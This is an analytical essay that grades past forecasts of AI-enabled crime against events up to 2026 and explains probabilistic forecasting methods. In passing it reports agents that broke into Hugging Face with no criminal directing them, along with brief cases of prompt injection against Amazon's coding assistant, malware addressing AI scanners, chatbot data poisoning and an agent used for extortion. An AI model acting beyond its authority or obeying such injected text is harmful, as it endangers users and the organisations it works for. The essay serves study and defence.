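If the organisers had added all four scores, crashing a market would have ranked well above average because of the damage it would cause, although hardly anyone could do it. Taking the minimum of the two halves means that a crime ranks high only if it is both feasible and serious. Scores can still cancel out within each half, so a crime that is almost impossible to commit (−1.5) but also almost impossible to stop (+1.5) gets an average chance of success. The formula also counts profit only towards how bad the crime is, although Herley's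 work on attackers' costs suggests that profit largely determines whether anyone tries.

### What happened to the 20 crimes

The paper's abstract gives the number of crimes as 18, but the text describes 20, the number UCL also announced. The verdicts below use the same scale as those for the 2020 forecasts. They cover events up to December 2026 and are based only on cases in which offenders used AI, attacked it or pretended to have it.

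| Crime | UCL's concern | Verdict | Evidence | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake audio and video of real people | High | Happened widely | Fraudsters clone the voices of relatives, bosses and officials | Amplified |
| Driverless vehicles as weapons | High | Did not happen | Attackers still drive the vehicles themselves | Amplified |
| Tailored phishing | High | Happened widely | Criminals routinely write phishing messages with AI | Amplified |
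| Disrupting AI-controlled systems | High | Happened rarely | In 2025 a hacker hid an order to delete users' files in Amazon's coding assistant, but it failed | New |
| Large-scale blackmail | High | Happened rarely | In 2025 one criminal used an agent to extort at least 17 organisations | Amplified |
| AI-written fake news | High | Happened widely | By 2025 the company NewsGuard had counted more than 1,200 unreliable AI-written news sites | Amplified |
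| Criminal use of military robots | Medium | Did not happen | No case is known | Amplified |
| "Snake oil" sold as AI | Medium | Happened widely | In 2025 American prosecutors charged the founder of a shopping app whose "AI" was allegedly workers in the Philippines | Amplified |
| Poisoning the data AI learns from | Medium | Happened rarely | Pro-Russian sites publish articles apparently meant for chatbots to absorb | New |
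| Cyberattacks that learn | Medium | Happened rarely | Chinese spies used an AI model against about 30 organisations | Amplified |
| Autonomous attack drones | Medium | Did not happen | Mexican gangs drop bombs from drones, but people steer them | New |
| Locking people out of online services | Medium | Did not happen | People organise false complaints to get accounts closed, but no AI-run campaign is known | Amplified |
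| Tricking face recognition | Medium | Happened widely | In 2025 police in Vietnam arrested a gang accused of using AI-made faces to launder money | New |
| Crashing a financial market | Medium | Did not happen | No case is known | Amplified |
| Exploiting biased algorithms | Low | Happened widely | People were already gaming search results in 2019 | Amplified |
| Burglar robots | Low | Did not happen | No case is known | Amplified |
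| Evading AI detection | Low | Happened rarely | Malicious software found in 2025 contained a note telling AI scanners that it was safe, but it failed | New |
| AI-written fake reviews | Low | Happened widely | American regulators banned them in 2024 | Amplified |
| AI-assisted stalking | Low | Happened rarely | In 2025 a Massachusetts man admitted stalking a professor, partly with chatbots that posed as her | Amplified |
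| Forged art and music | Low | Happened widely | Sellers publish AI-made books and songs under invented or stolen names | Amplified |

The totals for each level of concern are:

| UCL's concern | Happened widely | Happened rarely | Did not happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The top six and the bottom six have the same results, partly because some of the low-ranked crimes were easy to predict. People already faked reviews and gamed algorithms in 2019, and the delegates ranked these crimes near the bottom because they did little damage, not because they were unlikely.

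The achievability ratings were a better guide. The paper indicates how achievable the delegates thought 12 of the crimes were. Of the five they considered easy (impersonation, driverless vehicles, tailored phishing, fake news and snake oil), four became common. Of the seven they thought difficult or doubtful (blackmail, disrupting AI systems, poisoned data, learning cyberattacks, crashing a market, evading detection and forgery), only forgery did. If the ratings were unrelated to the outcomes, a split at least this good would happen by chance about one time in 22. But one person judged which crimes had become common, and already knew the delegates' ratings, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Forecasters should still estimate whether a crime will happen separately from how bad it would be.

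Seven of the 15 amplified crimes (47%) became common, compared with one of the five new ones (20%). The 2020 forecasts had similar rates, 53% and 25%.

### Impersonation and phishing

The delegates ranked fake audio and video first, with high scores on all four dimensions. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) was the first of the bureau's yearly internet crime reports to have a section on AI. Americans filed 22,364 complaints linked to AI and reported losing $893 million. These made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. The average loss per AI-linked complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints.

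Most of this money, $632 million, was lost to investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) puts AI-linked losses from business email fraud at just over $30 million. AI was linked to about 7% of reported investment losses but only 1% of business email losses, even though the best-known deepfake frauds, such as the one against Arup, were business email fraud. These figures fit the UCL delegates' expectation that impersonation would work better against individuals than against institutions.

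The FBI's total could be too high or too low as a measure of deepfakes. SecureWorld calls it a minimum, since victims often don't notice that AI was used. But the total might also include victims who mentioned AI because they were promised profits from AI trading software that didn't exist, and those cases would belong under snake oil.

Most victims also never complain to the FBI. A survey of more than 5,100 adults, described in Gallup's *Americans Lost an Estimated $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026), suggests that scammers took money from 15 million Americans that year. The estimated $68 billion loss is more than three times what the FBI recorded. If AI's share of that loss were also 4%, AI-linked losses would be about $3 billion.

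Victims aged 60 and over lost $352 million to AI-linked crime, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. That is 39% of the total, only slightly more than their 37% share of all reported losses, although people often describe cloned voices as a danger to grandparents in particular.

The family emergency call also predates the technology. In *AI enabled future crime*, a summary of UCL's research for the Police Foundation, Greatrix mentions criminals in Mexico who used actors to play the relatives. An agreed family password protects against both the actor and the clone, so this is an amplified crime.

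Forecasts of tailored phishing are harder to judge. Phishing complaints to the FBI fell by about 1% from 2024 to 2025, to 191,561, but reported losses tripled from about $70 million to $216 million. Better-aimed messages could explain this, but so could a few very large thefts. The FBI's totals also don't show how many of the messages involved AI. KnowBe4, which sells anti-phishing training, found signs of AI in more than four in five of the phishing emails it examined in late 2024 and early 2025.

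The workshop's delegates expected criminals to use details from each victim's social media, so a polished AI-written email sent to a million people doesn't count. The verdict here, "happened widely", is therefore the least certain in the table. If it were changed to "happened rarely", only two of the six top-ranked crimes would have become common, fewer than among the lowest-ranked crimes.

### Blackmail and driverless vehicles

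Blackmail is profitable only if the victim will pay more to keep a secret than it costs to find. The delegates thought AI could lower that cost by searching emails, browsing histories and social media for weaknesses, and could then write a threat to suit each person. They rated this crime high for profit but fairly low for achievability, because it needed a lot of data and several AI techniques working together.

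In August 2025, Anthropic described a very similar case, in which one criminal used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and government bodies. The agent went through the stolen files, helped decide how much to demand and wrote a threatening note for each victim. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The delegates, however, had imagined blackmail of large numbers of individuals rather than a few organisations.

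The FBI has recorded no such surge. Extortion complaints rose by about 3% in 2025, to 89,129, but reported losses fell from about $143 million to $122 million. The FBI also received more than 75,000 reports of sextortion, in which criminals threaten to publish sexual images. These crimes often begin when a stranger persuades someone to send a picture, which doesn't require AI. Victims under 20 made 11,316 of the reports and lost an average of about $115. Shame is bound to keep some victims from reporting these crimes, so the true trend could be different.

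No one is known to have used a driverless vehicle as a weapon. The delegates argued that driverless vehicles would remove the need to recruit drivers and let one person carry out several attacks. But there has been no shortage of terrorists willing to drive and die, and trucks are easy to rent. On New Year's Day 2025, a man drove a rented pickup truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people.

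The workshop did not cover what the offender would do otherwise, which matters a great deal for a crime that already has a cheap and simple version. The organisers noted that attacks with driverless cars would be harder than ordinary ones because the cars would have safety systems to override, but the delegates still rated them highly achievable. The opportunity is also recent, as driverless taxis have carried the public in several American cities for only a few years.

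### Brundage and colleagues' five-year view

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is the best-known early report on the subject. Brundage, Avin and 24 colleagues, two of whom later helped found Anthropic, considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years. They expected AI to expand existing threats, introduce new ones and make attacks more effective, better targeted and harder to trace. At the time, they knew of no documented AI-based attack outside research. The table scores seven of their examples at the end of the five years and again in late 2026.

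| Expected misuse | By February 2023 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation with synthetic voice or video | Happened rarely: the cloned chief executive in 2019 | Happened widely |
| Automated, personalised phishing | Did not happen | Happened widely, with the doubts above |
| Fake videos of national leaders | Happened rarely: in 2022 a fake President Zelensky told Ukrainian troops to surrender | Happened widely |
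| Chatbots that negotiate with ransomware victims | Did not happen | Happened rarely: one gang offered this in 2025 |
| Hacking tools that adapt to the target | Did not happen | Happened rarely |
| Attacks on the weaknesses of AI systems | Happened rarely: doctored photographs fooled face checks in China | Happened rarely |
| Drone swarms used by criminals or terrorists | Did not happen | Did not happen |

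None of the seven scenarios was common by early 2023, but three were by late 2026. It would be harsh to call the early misses errors, because the paper's five-year limit applied to the technology it covered, and the paper states that its scenarios are not definitive forecasts. The delay is still useful to anyone who has to date a forecast. In 2016 two researchers at the security company ZeroFox built a program that wrote personalised phishing tweets. Criminals took about seven years to start using AI in phishing on a large scale, and did so only after chatbots had made it easy for people who couldn't build such a program themselves.

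The best idea in the report by Brundage and colleagues was that cheaper attacks would make it worthwhile to target people whom attackers used to ignore. This is the reasoning behind the profit threshold, and it would have been a better starting point for a forecast than the report's invented scenarios, such as the one in which a cleaning robot with a bomb inside kills a finance minister.

### King and colleagues' five areas

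King and colleagues reviewed academic papers instead of asking experts. In October 2017 they searched five databases for each area of crime in Archbold, the standard handbook for English criminal lawyers. They kept only threats that were plausible with existing technology and required AI. Five areas remained. The searches found no significant results for nine others, including money laundering and firearms.

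| Area | Threat described | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial markets | Trading software that learns to deceive, and bots that talk up worthless shares | Deceptive trading software is known mainly from simulations. The FBI received about 1,600 complaints about fake investment clubs in 2025, with losses of $160 million, but nobody knows how many used bots |
| Drugs | Smuggling by unmanned submarine | Happened rarely: Colombia's navy seized one in July 2025 |
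| Offences against the person | Harassment with fake sexual videos, and torture by interrogation robots | Harassment happened widely, while no case of robot torture is known |
| Sexual offences | Robots and chatbots that might encourage abuse | Too vague, as the researchers themselves left the question open |
| Theft and fraud | Bots that befriend people for their data, automated phishing and cloned voices | Happened widely |

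The submarine forecast made sense because a submarine without a crew has nobody aboard to arrest. Prosecutors in Tampa, Florida, won more than 500 cases against smugglers who used crewed submarines between 2000 and 2016, with average sentences of ten years. The uncrewed submarine found in Colombia carried a satellite antenna, which suggests that people steered it remotely, so it was probably not autonomous.

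King and colleagues were also the only group of the three to treat fake sexual videos of private people as a separate threat. The UCL list has no entry for them, and Brundage and colleagues wrote about fake videos of politicians instead. By May 2025 the problem was common enough that the United States made publishing such images without consent a federal crime. None of the three forecasts had an entry for AI-generated images of child abuse. In 2024 the American centre that collects reports of child exploitation received 67,000 reports involving generative AI, up from 4,700 the year before.

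A literature review can cover only threats that someone has already written about, and it reflects the technology of its day. King and colleagues doubted that software could manipulate one person over a long period, because conversational AI was too limited, so they expected criminals to have a human take over the chat. This was sensible in 2017, but romance fraudsters have since begun to use chatbots.

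### Who foresaw agents

Of the three groups, King and colleagues came closest to describing the agents that now book flights and pay bills for their users. They defined AI by its ability to act, calling it a "reservoir of smart agency on tap". They warned that software agents might behave in ways nobody had planned, and they examined who would be liable. But their agents were mostly trading programs and social media bots, and the group didn't discuss criminals taking over an agent that holds someone else's money.

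Brundage and colleagues limited their report to deliberate misuse, which excluded attacks like the one on Hugging Face. In their conclusion, they expected powerful systems to which anyone could "just add your own goals", a fair description of many agents today, but they expected them in the longer term and gave them only a few lines.

*21st Century Crime* (Peters, 2019), a less well-known forecast, explained most clearly why a criminal would want an agent. This master's thesis by an official at the US Department of Homeland Security suggested that criminals might build "proxy AI systems" to hide their involvement and avoid risk. Peters took the idea from an earlier paper and developed four scenarios, about autonomous weapons, deepfakes, identity theft and fake kidnappings.

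The UCL organisers told delegates in their briefing that AI was a set of separate techniques, each good at one thing, and that a single system able to handle many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, was still "a distant prospect". Most researchers would have agreed in February 2019. During the workshop, news broke that OpenAI considered its new text generator, GPT-2, too dangerous to release in full. The delegates correctly took this as a sign that AI-written fake news was achievable. But GPT-2 was also an early version of the models that now run agents, and nobody seems to have asked what else a system that could write almost anything might do.

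Because of this view of AI, blackmail got a low achievability score, on the grounds that someone would have to combine several techniques. In the 2025 case, the agent did the different jobs itself. The error had little effect on the ranking, since blackmail still came in the top six. This view also led to omissions, which matter more. Apart from a general entry on disrupting AI systems, the list has nothing about hijacking an assistant to take its owner's money. It also has no entry for one person running a fraud that used to need a gang, or for AI committing an offence nobody ordered. The delegates sorted crimes by technique, so they had no obvious place for a crime that depends on one system being able to do the whole job.

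### Concern and likelihood

The UCL team could object that this test is unfair, because they ranked crimes by how worrying they were. UCL's announcement, *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020), also describes the ranking as one of concern. A rare crime can deserve a high rank if it would be terrible, as an attack with driverless cars would be. The organisers treated achievability and defeatability as a measure of likelihood, but these estimate whether an attempt would succeed, not how many people will try. The verdicts on frequency therefore don't show that the ranking was wrong, but they do show that it shouldn't be used as a list of the most probable crimes, as a reader of the headline easily might.

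The workshop also looked up to 15 years ahead, to 2034, and only about half of that time has passed, so all six crimes that haven't happened could still happen. But even if all six top-ranked crimes become common by 2034, at least three of the bottom six will have too, because they are already common.

The ranking looks better as a measure of harm. Impersonation came first, and AI-linked fraud now costs Americans hundreds of millions of dollars a year, probably far more than fake reviews or forged songs. The ranking does worse on crimes with a single victim. The delegates rated AI-assisted stalking low because each offender targets one person, so it "could not operate at scale", as Greatrix explains. In 2025 the FBI received 21,557 complaints of harassment and stalking, most of them probably unrelated to AI. If AI tools make stalking easier for thousands of people, the total harm could be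 large even if each offender has only one victim.

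## Putting a probability on a candidate crime

The UCL ranking shows which crimes worried the delegates most, but a bank considering a new security check needs to know how likely a crime is to occur by a certain date. Forecasters can estimate this from the record of earlier forecasts, by breaking the crime into the conditions it requires, or by pooling many people's judgements. These methods go wrong in different ways, so it helps to use more than one and find out why the answers differ.

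### Starting from a base rate

A base rate is how often similar events have happened or similar forecasts have come true. A forecaster should look for one before considering the details of the crime, because a detailed story can make an unlikely crime sound likely. According to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, many of the grant-maker's staff know to start with a base rate when they forecast the results of their own grants.

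*Project 2020* and the UCL list together contain nine new crimes. Two of the nine (22%) became common within seven or eight years, but seven (78%) happened at least once, some only as failed attempts. The right base rate therefore depends on whether the forecast is about a crime happening at all or becoming common. The sample is also tiny, so the 95% confidence interval for two out of nine runs from about 6% to 55%.

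A forecast for the next two years also needs a lower figure than one for the next seven. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, give the formula for a risk that builds up over time:

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

where f is the chance of the event in one year and T is the number of years. In their example, a 1% yearly chance of nuclear war becomes 63% over a century. People who simply add the years together get 100%, and people who average them get 1%. A forecaster can also run the formula backwards, from the seven-year record to a yearly chance.

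| Event | Share of the nine new crimes after about seven years | Implied chance per year | Implied chance within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The crime becomes common | 22% | 3.5% | 7% |
| The crime happens at least once | 78% | 19% | 35% |

The formula gives every year the same risk, but a new product is usually safer in its early years, when few people own it and there are few targets. For a product that millions of people already use, the two-year figures may be too low.

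### Breaking the crime into conditions

A base rate assigns the same probability to every new crime on the list. To distinguish between them, a forecaster can list the conditions a particular crime requires and estimate the probability of each. One example is the long con on people with little money, which human fraudsters mostly don't bother with. The forecaster might ask whether, by the end of 2028, a gang will use agents to take less than $500 each from at least 1,000 people, through weeks of conversation in which agents write all of the gang's messages. The probabilities below are only for illustration.

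| Condition | Question | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capability exists | Can an agent keep up a convincing conversation for weeks? | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Offenders can get it | If so, can a gang run a model that will do this without refusing? | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| The crime pays | If so, does an average attempt bring in more than it costs? | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Guardians fail | If so, do banks and messaging companies fail to stop the gang before it reaches 1,000 victims? | 0.4 | 0.144 |

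The forecast is 14.4%. Anyone who disagrees can point to the figure they think is wrong. Different people can also estimate the conditions they know about, so an AI engineer could estimate the first and a bank's fraud team the last.

Each question after the first begins with "if so" because the multiplication is correct only when every probability assumes that the earlier conditions hold. In symbols,

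P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

The last two conditions show why this matters. A con that pays is probably one that guardians are bad at stopping. Suppose guardians fail 40% of the time when the con pays and only 10% of the time when it doesn't. Since the con pays half the time, guardians fail 25% of the time overall. A forecaster who put 25% into the table instead of 40% would get 9% rather than 14.4%.

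Splitting a crime into more conditions also tends to lower the estimate. Ten conditions at 90% each give 35%, and ten at 80% give 11%, so a sceptic can make nearly any crime look unlikely by listing enough conditions and forgetting that success at one step makes success at the next more likely. Four or five conditions are usually enough.

Trying a low and a high value for each condition helps. With 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 the product is about 3%, and with 0.95, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 it is about 36%. The value for the guardians triples, from 0.2 to 0.6, while the value for the capability rises by less than a fifth, from 0.8 to 0.95. Asking banks how they catch romance fraud would therefore improve this forecast more than spending the same time reading about new AI models.

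The table also covers only one route to the crime. A gang might keep a few human workers to rescue failing conversations, or a state might run the fraud at a loss to raise foreign currency. If there is a 5% chance that the crime happens some other way when the main route fails, the total probability is 0.144 + 0.856 × 0.05, or about 19%. Leaving out routes always makes the forecast too low, and some crimes have no ordinary route at all. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no criminal behind them and nothing to sell, so a forecast based on whether offenders could get the tools and make a profit would have put the probability of that break-in close to zero.

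The resolution criteria introduce an error in the other direction because they require a document. If police would identify such a gang 70% of the time, the 19% chance of the crime gives only a 13% chance of a "yes".

### Revising after a warning sign

Suppose that a year later a seller on a criminal forum offers agents that run romance frauds from the first message to the last payment. Hughes and colleagues looked for services like this and had found none by July 2026. The forecaster has to judge how likely such an advertisement would be if the forecast were true, and how likely if it were false. With estimates of 50% and 10%, the advertisement is five times as likely if the forecast is true.

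This ratio is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 14.4% gives odds of 0.144 ÷ 0.856, or 0.168. By Bayes' rule, multiplying these odds by five gives new odds of 0.841, which convert to a probability of 0.841 ÷ 1.841, or about 46%. Even with this strong sign, the crime is slightly less likely than not, because its starting probability was low.

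If no advertisement appears, that is evidence too. The forecaster saw a 50% chance of no advertisement if the crime was coming and a 90% chance if it wasn't, so he multiplies the odds by 0.5 ÷ 0.9, and his probability falls to about 9%. People tend to forget this step, and a forecaster who revises only on bad news will keep raising his estimate.

A second advertisement should usually raise the forecast much less than the first. Treating it as independent evidence would take the forecast from 46% to 81%, but the second seller may have copied the first or be the same person. News of a worrying laboratory demonstration should hardly change the forecast, since researchers publish such demonstrations whether or not criminals are interested.

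Some evidence from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting contest that Tetlock helped run, suggests that this work improves forecasts. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the people with the lowest Brier scores spent more time updating their forecasts, and did better when they were trained in probability and when they worked in teams. Part of this is only correlation, because people who care more about the contest probably both update more and forecast better.

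### Scoring the forecast

The Brier score for the 14.4% forecast is (0.144 − 1)², or 0.73, if the long con happens and 0.144², or 0.02, if it doesn't. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25 either way.

The Brier score, where lower is better, is a "proper" scoring rule, meaning that people get the best score on average by stating what they really believe. A forecaster who believes 14.4% and says so can expect a score of 0.144 × 0.73 + 0.856 × 0.02, or about 0.123. Saying 1% to look decisive raises the expected score to about 0.141. The 1% forecast scores better if the crime doesn't happen, which the forecaster expects about six times in seven, but very badly if it does.

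The difference between 0.123 and 0.141 is small compared with the luck in any one result. It would take about 110 such forecasts to show with reasonable confidence that the honest forecaster was better. No one will ever make that many comparable forecasts of new agent crimes, so a single score is very weak evidence of whether the method worked. Forecasters who want to know how accurate they are should also answer many ordinary questions about crime that can be settled within months.

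### Pooling forecasts in a tournament

Averaging several people's forecasts usually beats most of those people, because some guess too high and others too low. Tetlock and colleagues add that a simple average is enough if everybody has the same information and makes random mistakes. If each person knows something different, the average is too close to the base rate. Suppose three people start from a base rate of 7% and each moves to 20% for a separate good reason. Their average is 20%, but someone who knew all three reasons and found them unrelated would apply all three updates to the odds and reach about 73%. In practice the reasons overlap, so the right figure lies somewhere between 20% and 73%, and the three should discuss their reasons.

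The most relevant test is the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament, which Brooks, Rosenzweig and Beck describe in *Findings From the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament* (2023). They ran it for about 18 months, until June 2023, with Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts. It scored 32 questions as yes-or-no, such as whether a cyberattack would disrupt the men's football World Cup. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, which is 0 for a forecast of 50%, 1 for complete certainty in the right answer, and negative for leaning the wrong way. The percentages in brackets convert each score into the probability that a forecaster would have to assign to the right answer on every question to earn it.

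| Forecast | White Hat, 32 questions | All Metaculus yes-or-no questions, about 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the community | 0.43 (67%) | 0.29 (61%) |
| Metaculus's weighted version, in which people with better records count for more | 0.64 (78%) | 0.33 (63%) |

The scores were about 50% and 90% better than usual, but the questions may have been easier. Of the 31 that were yes-or-no from the start, 30 ended in "no". The exception was whether the American government would say that Russia had tried to influence the 2022 elections, which is not a new kind of attack. The pooled forecast was on the right side of 50% in 28 of the 31, so answering "no" to every question would have been right more often. Answering 10% to every question would have scored about 0.75, higher than the weighted version.

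Nobody could have been sure in advance that a flat 10% would do so well, but the result suggests starting from a low probability. Spectacular, specific events seldom happen within a year, even in a field where journalists report attacks every day, and the chance for an average question of this sort is a few per cent. Brooks and colleagues had expected experienced practitioners to foresee unlikely attacks better than the public, and concluded that the tournament was mostly good at predicting that things wouldn't happen. They recommend asking fewer questions about rare shocks and adding a control group of industry experts for comparison.

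The tournament's forecasts scored about half as high as usual on questions whose answer was a number or a date, though there were only five of these. The organisers declared six of the 43 questions ambiguous, in several cases because a company had stopped publishing the statistic the question relied on, such as the average price of a ransomware kit.

Few tournaments have covered AI crime. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) drew 327 forecasts from only 67 forecasters, and most candidate crimes would attract fewer people. RAND has since closed the platform.

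AI models could fill the gap. They probably now match superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting contests, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Metaculus (2026) also ran a contest in which 173 bots forecast 297 questions, partly to compare them with the best human forecasters. A model can revise a forecast daily for pennies. But many copies of one model don't provide the independent judgments of a crowd, since they tend to make the same mistake. These contests also use questions that resolve within weeks or months, the kind with the most past data to learn from.

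### When preparing is worth the cost

A forecast of 14.4% sounds like a reason to do nothing, but that depends on what preparing costs. If C is the cost of preparing and L is the loss that preparing would avoid, preparing is worthwhile on average when

P > C ÷ L

Suppose a bank could spend £200,000 on a system that holds a customer's first payment to a stranger for a day, and the system would prevent £2 million in losses if the long con arrived. The threshold is 200,000 ÷ 2,000,000, or 10%, so at a probability of 14.4% the bank should buy it. If the delay would stop only half of those losses, L is £1 million and the threshold is 20%, so the bank should not buy it. L counts only the losses the measure prevents, and people who use the whole loss instead will overspend.

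With the formula, people can also sometimes agree on whether to adopt a measure without agreeing on the probability. If their estimates range from 3% to 36%, a measure with a threshold of 1%, such as a page of advice to staff, is worth having on any of them, while one with a threshold of 50% isn't worth having even at 36%.

The bank could also wait for the warning sign. From the figures above, the probability that the sign appears is 0.144 × 0.5 + 0.856 × 0.1, or about 16%. If it appears, the forecast rises to 46%.

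| Choice | Calculation | Average net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 0.144 × £2 million − £200,000 | £88,000 |
| Wait, and the sign comes before any losses | 0.158 × (0.457 × £2 million − £200,000) | about £113,000 |
| Wait, and the sign comes after half the losses | 0.158 × (0.457 × £1 million − £200,000) | about £41,000 |

Waiting for a warning sign makes sense only if the sign arrives early enough to build the system in time. A bank has good reason to wait if it can switch a measure on in a day, but if the measure takes a year to install and the fraud spreads in three months, the bank has to decide based on the first forecast. One sensible compromise is to pay for the slow parts first, such as writing the software, and postpone the parts that annoy customers.

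### How long-range technology forecasts turned out

None of this is much use if people can't foresee technology, and studies of old forecasts seem to disagree about whether they can. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, had ten senior US Army scientists judge 81 forecasts from the 1990s about weapons and equipment in 2020. Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, checked forecasts that named a date. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied a similar method to 423 forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to spacecraft.

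| Study | What counted as right | Share that was right |
|---|---|---|
| Kott and Perconti | By 2020 a working system existed or was on sale in any advanced country | 76%, with partial credit |
| Fye and colleagues | The event came within 30% of the forecast period either side of the date | 38–39% up to ten years ahead, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | The same rule, or the forecast's own range of dates | 36% |

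Most of the disagreement comes from the middle column. Under the 30% rule, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 is right only if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti accepted anything that existed by the target date, which is much easier to predict than when it will first appear.

Their standard is very close to the first condition in the long-con table, that the capability exists. Kott and Perconti also found that forecasts about information technology were more accurate (87%) than those about physical systems (65%), and they cite an older study in which forecasts were about 80% right for computers and communications and less than 50% right for other fields. These results are decent support for a high figure in the table's first row. None of the studies tested whether offenders would get hold of something, profit from it or get past the guardians. The studies also didn't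 measure surprises, as Kott and Perconti admit, so we can't tell from them how many developments like ransomware the forecasters missed.

Mullins found that forecasts from numerical trends were right 49% of the time and expert forecasts 17%, compared with 21% for random guesses. She concludes that every method beat guessing, but she tested whether each method was worse than guessing and counted it as better if she couldn't prove it was worse. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND report, so the 17% may reflect one bad report. Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the study, advises against drawing major conclusions from it.

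Open Philanthropy is doubtful about the whole literature on long-range forecasting, because most old forecasts lacked probabilities, a simple baseline for comparison and much reward for being right. The best-designed exception is a study by Tetlock and colleagues, who scored probabilities that people gave in 1988 and 1997 for events up to 25 years later. Specialists beat well-informed generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. The samples were small, and the researchers chose subjects that change slowly so that forecasters would have a chance.

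Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when. For a new crime, this suggests asking experts whether it is possible, then using trends such as the falling cost of an attempt to estimate when it will happen.

### Whether the old record still applies

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, has revised its dates repeatedly in one year. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved one member's date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly changed and that they were somewhat more confident. Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast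 that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. Previously, the member with the earliest forecast had given only a 50% chance of that before 2029.

The main reason was METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the estimate. METR found that the models' combined benchmark score had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. In August, the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November was less than 4% under the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model.

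If people who study AI full time can be that wrong over three months, a base rate from crimes that took seven years to develop seems unreliable. Forecasters have also mostly underestimated AI. In a late 2024 survey cited in Todd's (2026) *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Superforecasters, whose careful habits a forecaster of crime would want to copy, were especially prone to underestimate AI in a 2022 tournament, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Even on a test of hacking skill, the type of benchmark closest to crime, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*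 found that the median forecast for 2025 was 20 percentage points too low.

A base rate also fails when the trend changes. The security research firm Cyentia forecasts how likely organisations are to suffer a cyber incident, and its *Backtesting Incident Frequency Forecasts* tests its model against past years. The model did well from mid-2021, missed a steep rise from mid-2022 and had caught up a year later.

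But the new dates may be as unstable as the old ones. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on the assumptions, and METR left key evidence out of the public version. Earlier, in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was running at only about 65% of the pace in their scenario.

More importantly, these dates concern what AI can do, which is not the main obstacle in the long con. If the first condition became certain, the forecast would rise only from 14.4% to 16%. Todd notes that forecasters were badly wrong about mathematics, but most were right that AI would have little effect on employment and economic output by now. Criminals can also be slow to use what AI can do, as the seven years they took to adopt AI-written phishing suggest.

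This defence works only if faster AI progress doesn't change the other conditions, and it probably does. Better models make an attempt cheaper, and strong models that anyone can download make access easier. A forecaster can therefore estimate the crime's probability twice, once for fast progress and once for slow. Suppose the four conditions in the fast world are 1.0, 0.95, 0.7 and 0.5, which multiply to 33%. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at nearly everything before 2028. Using that range as the probability of the fast world, and 14.4% as the estimate for the slow world, gives a forecast between 21% and 27%, so their disagreement about dates moves the forecast by six points.

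The direction of the effect isn't certain either. Banks would have the better models too, and if guardians in the fast world failed only 20% of the time, the 33% would drop to 13%, a little below the slow world. A rougher method is to assume everything happens twice as fast, so that two years count as four and the base rate for a first case rises from 35% to 58%. That assumes criminals speed up as much as benchmark scores do, so it is better as an upper limit than as a forecast.

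On balance, the historical record is still a fair guide to how slowly criminals adopt a new tool, but a poor guide to what the tool will be able to do. A forecaster should therefore set deadlines of two years rather than ten and schedule revisions in advance. The AI Futures Project intended to revise quarterly, which was barely often enough between August and November.

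## Three forecasts worked from start to finish

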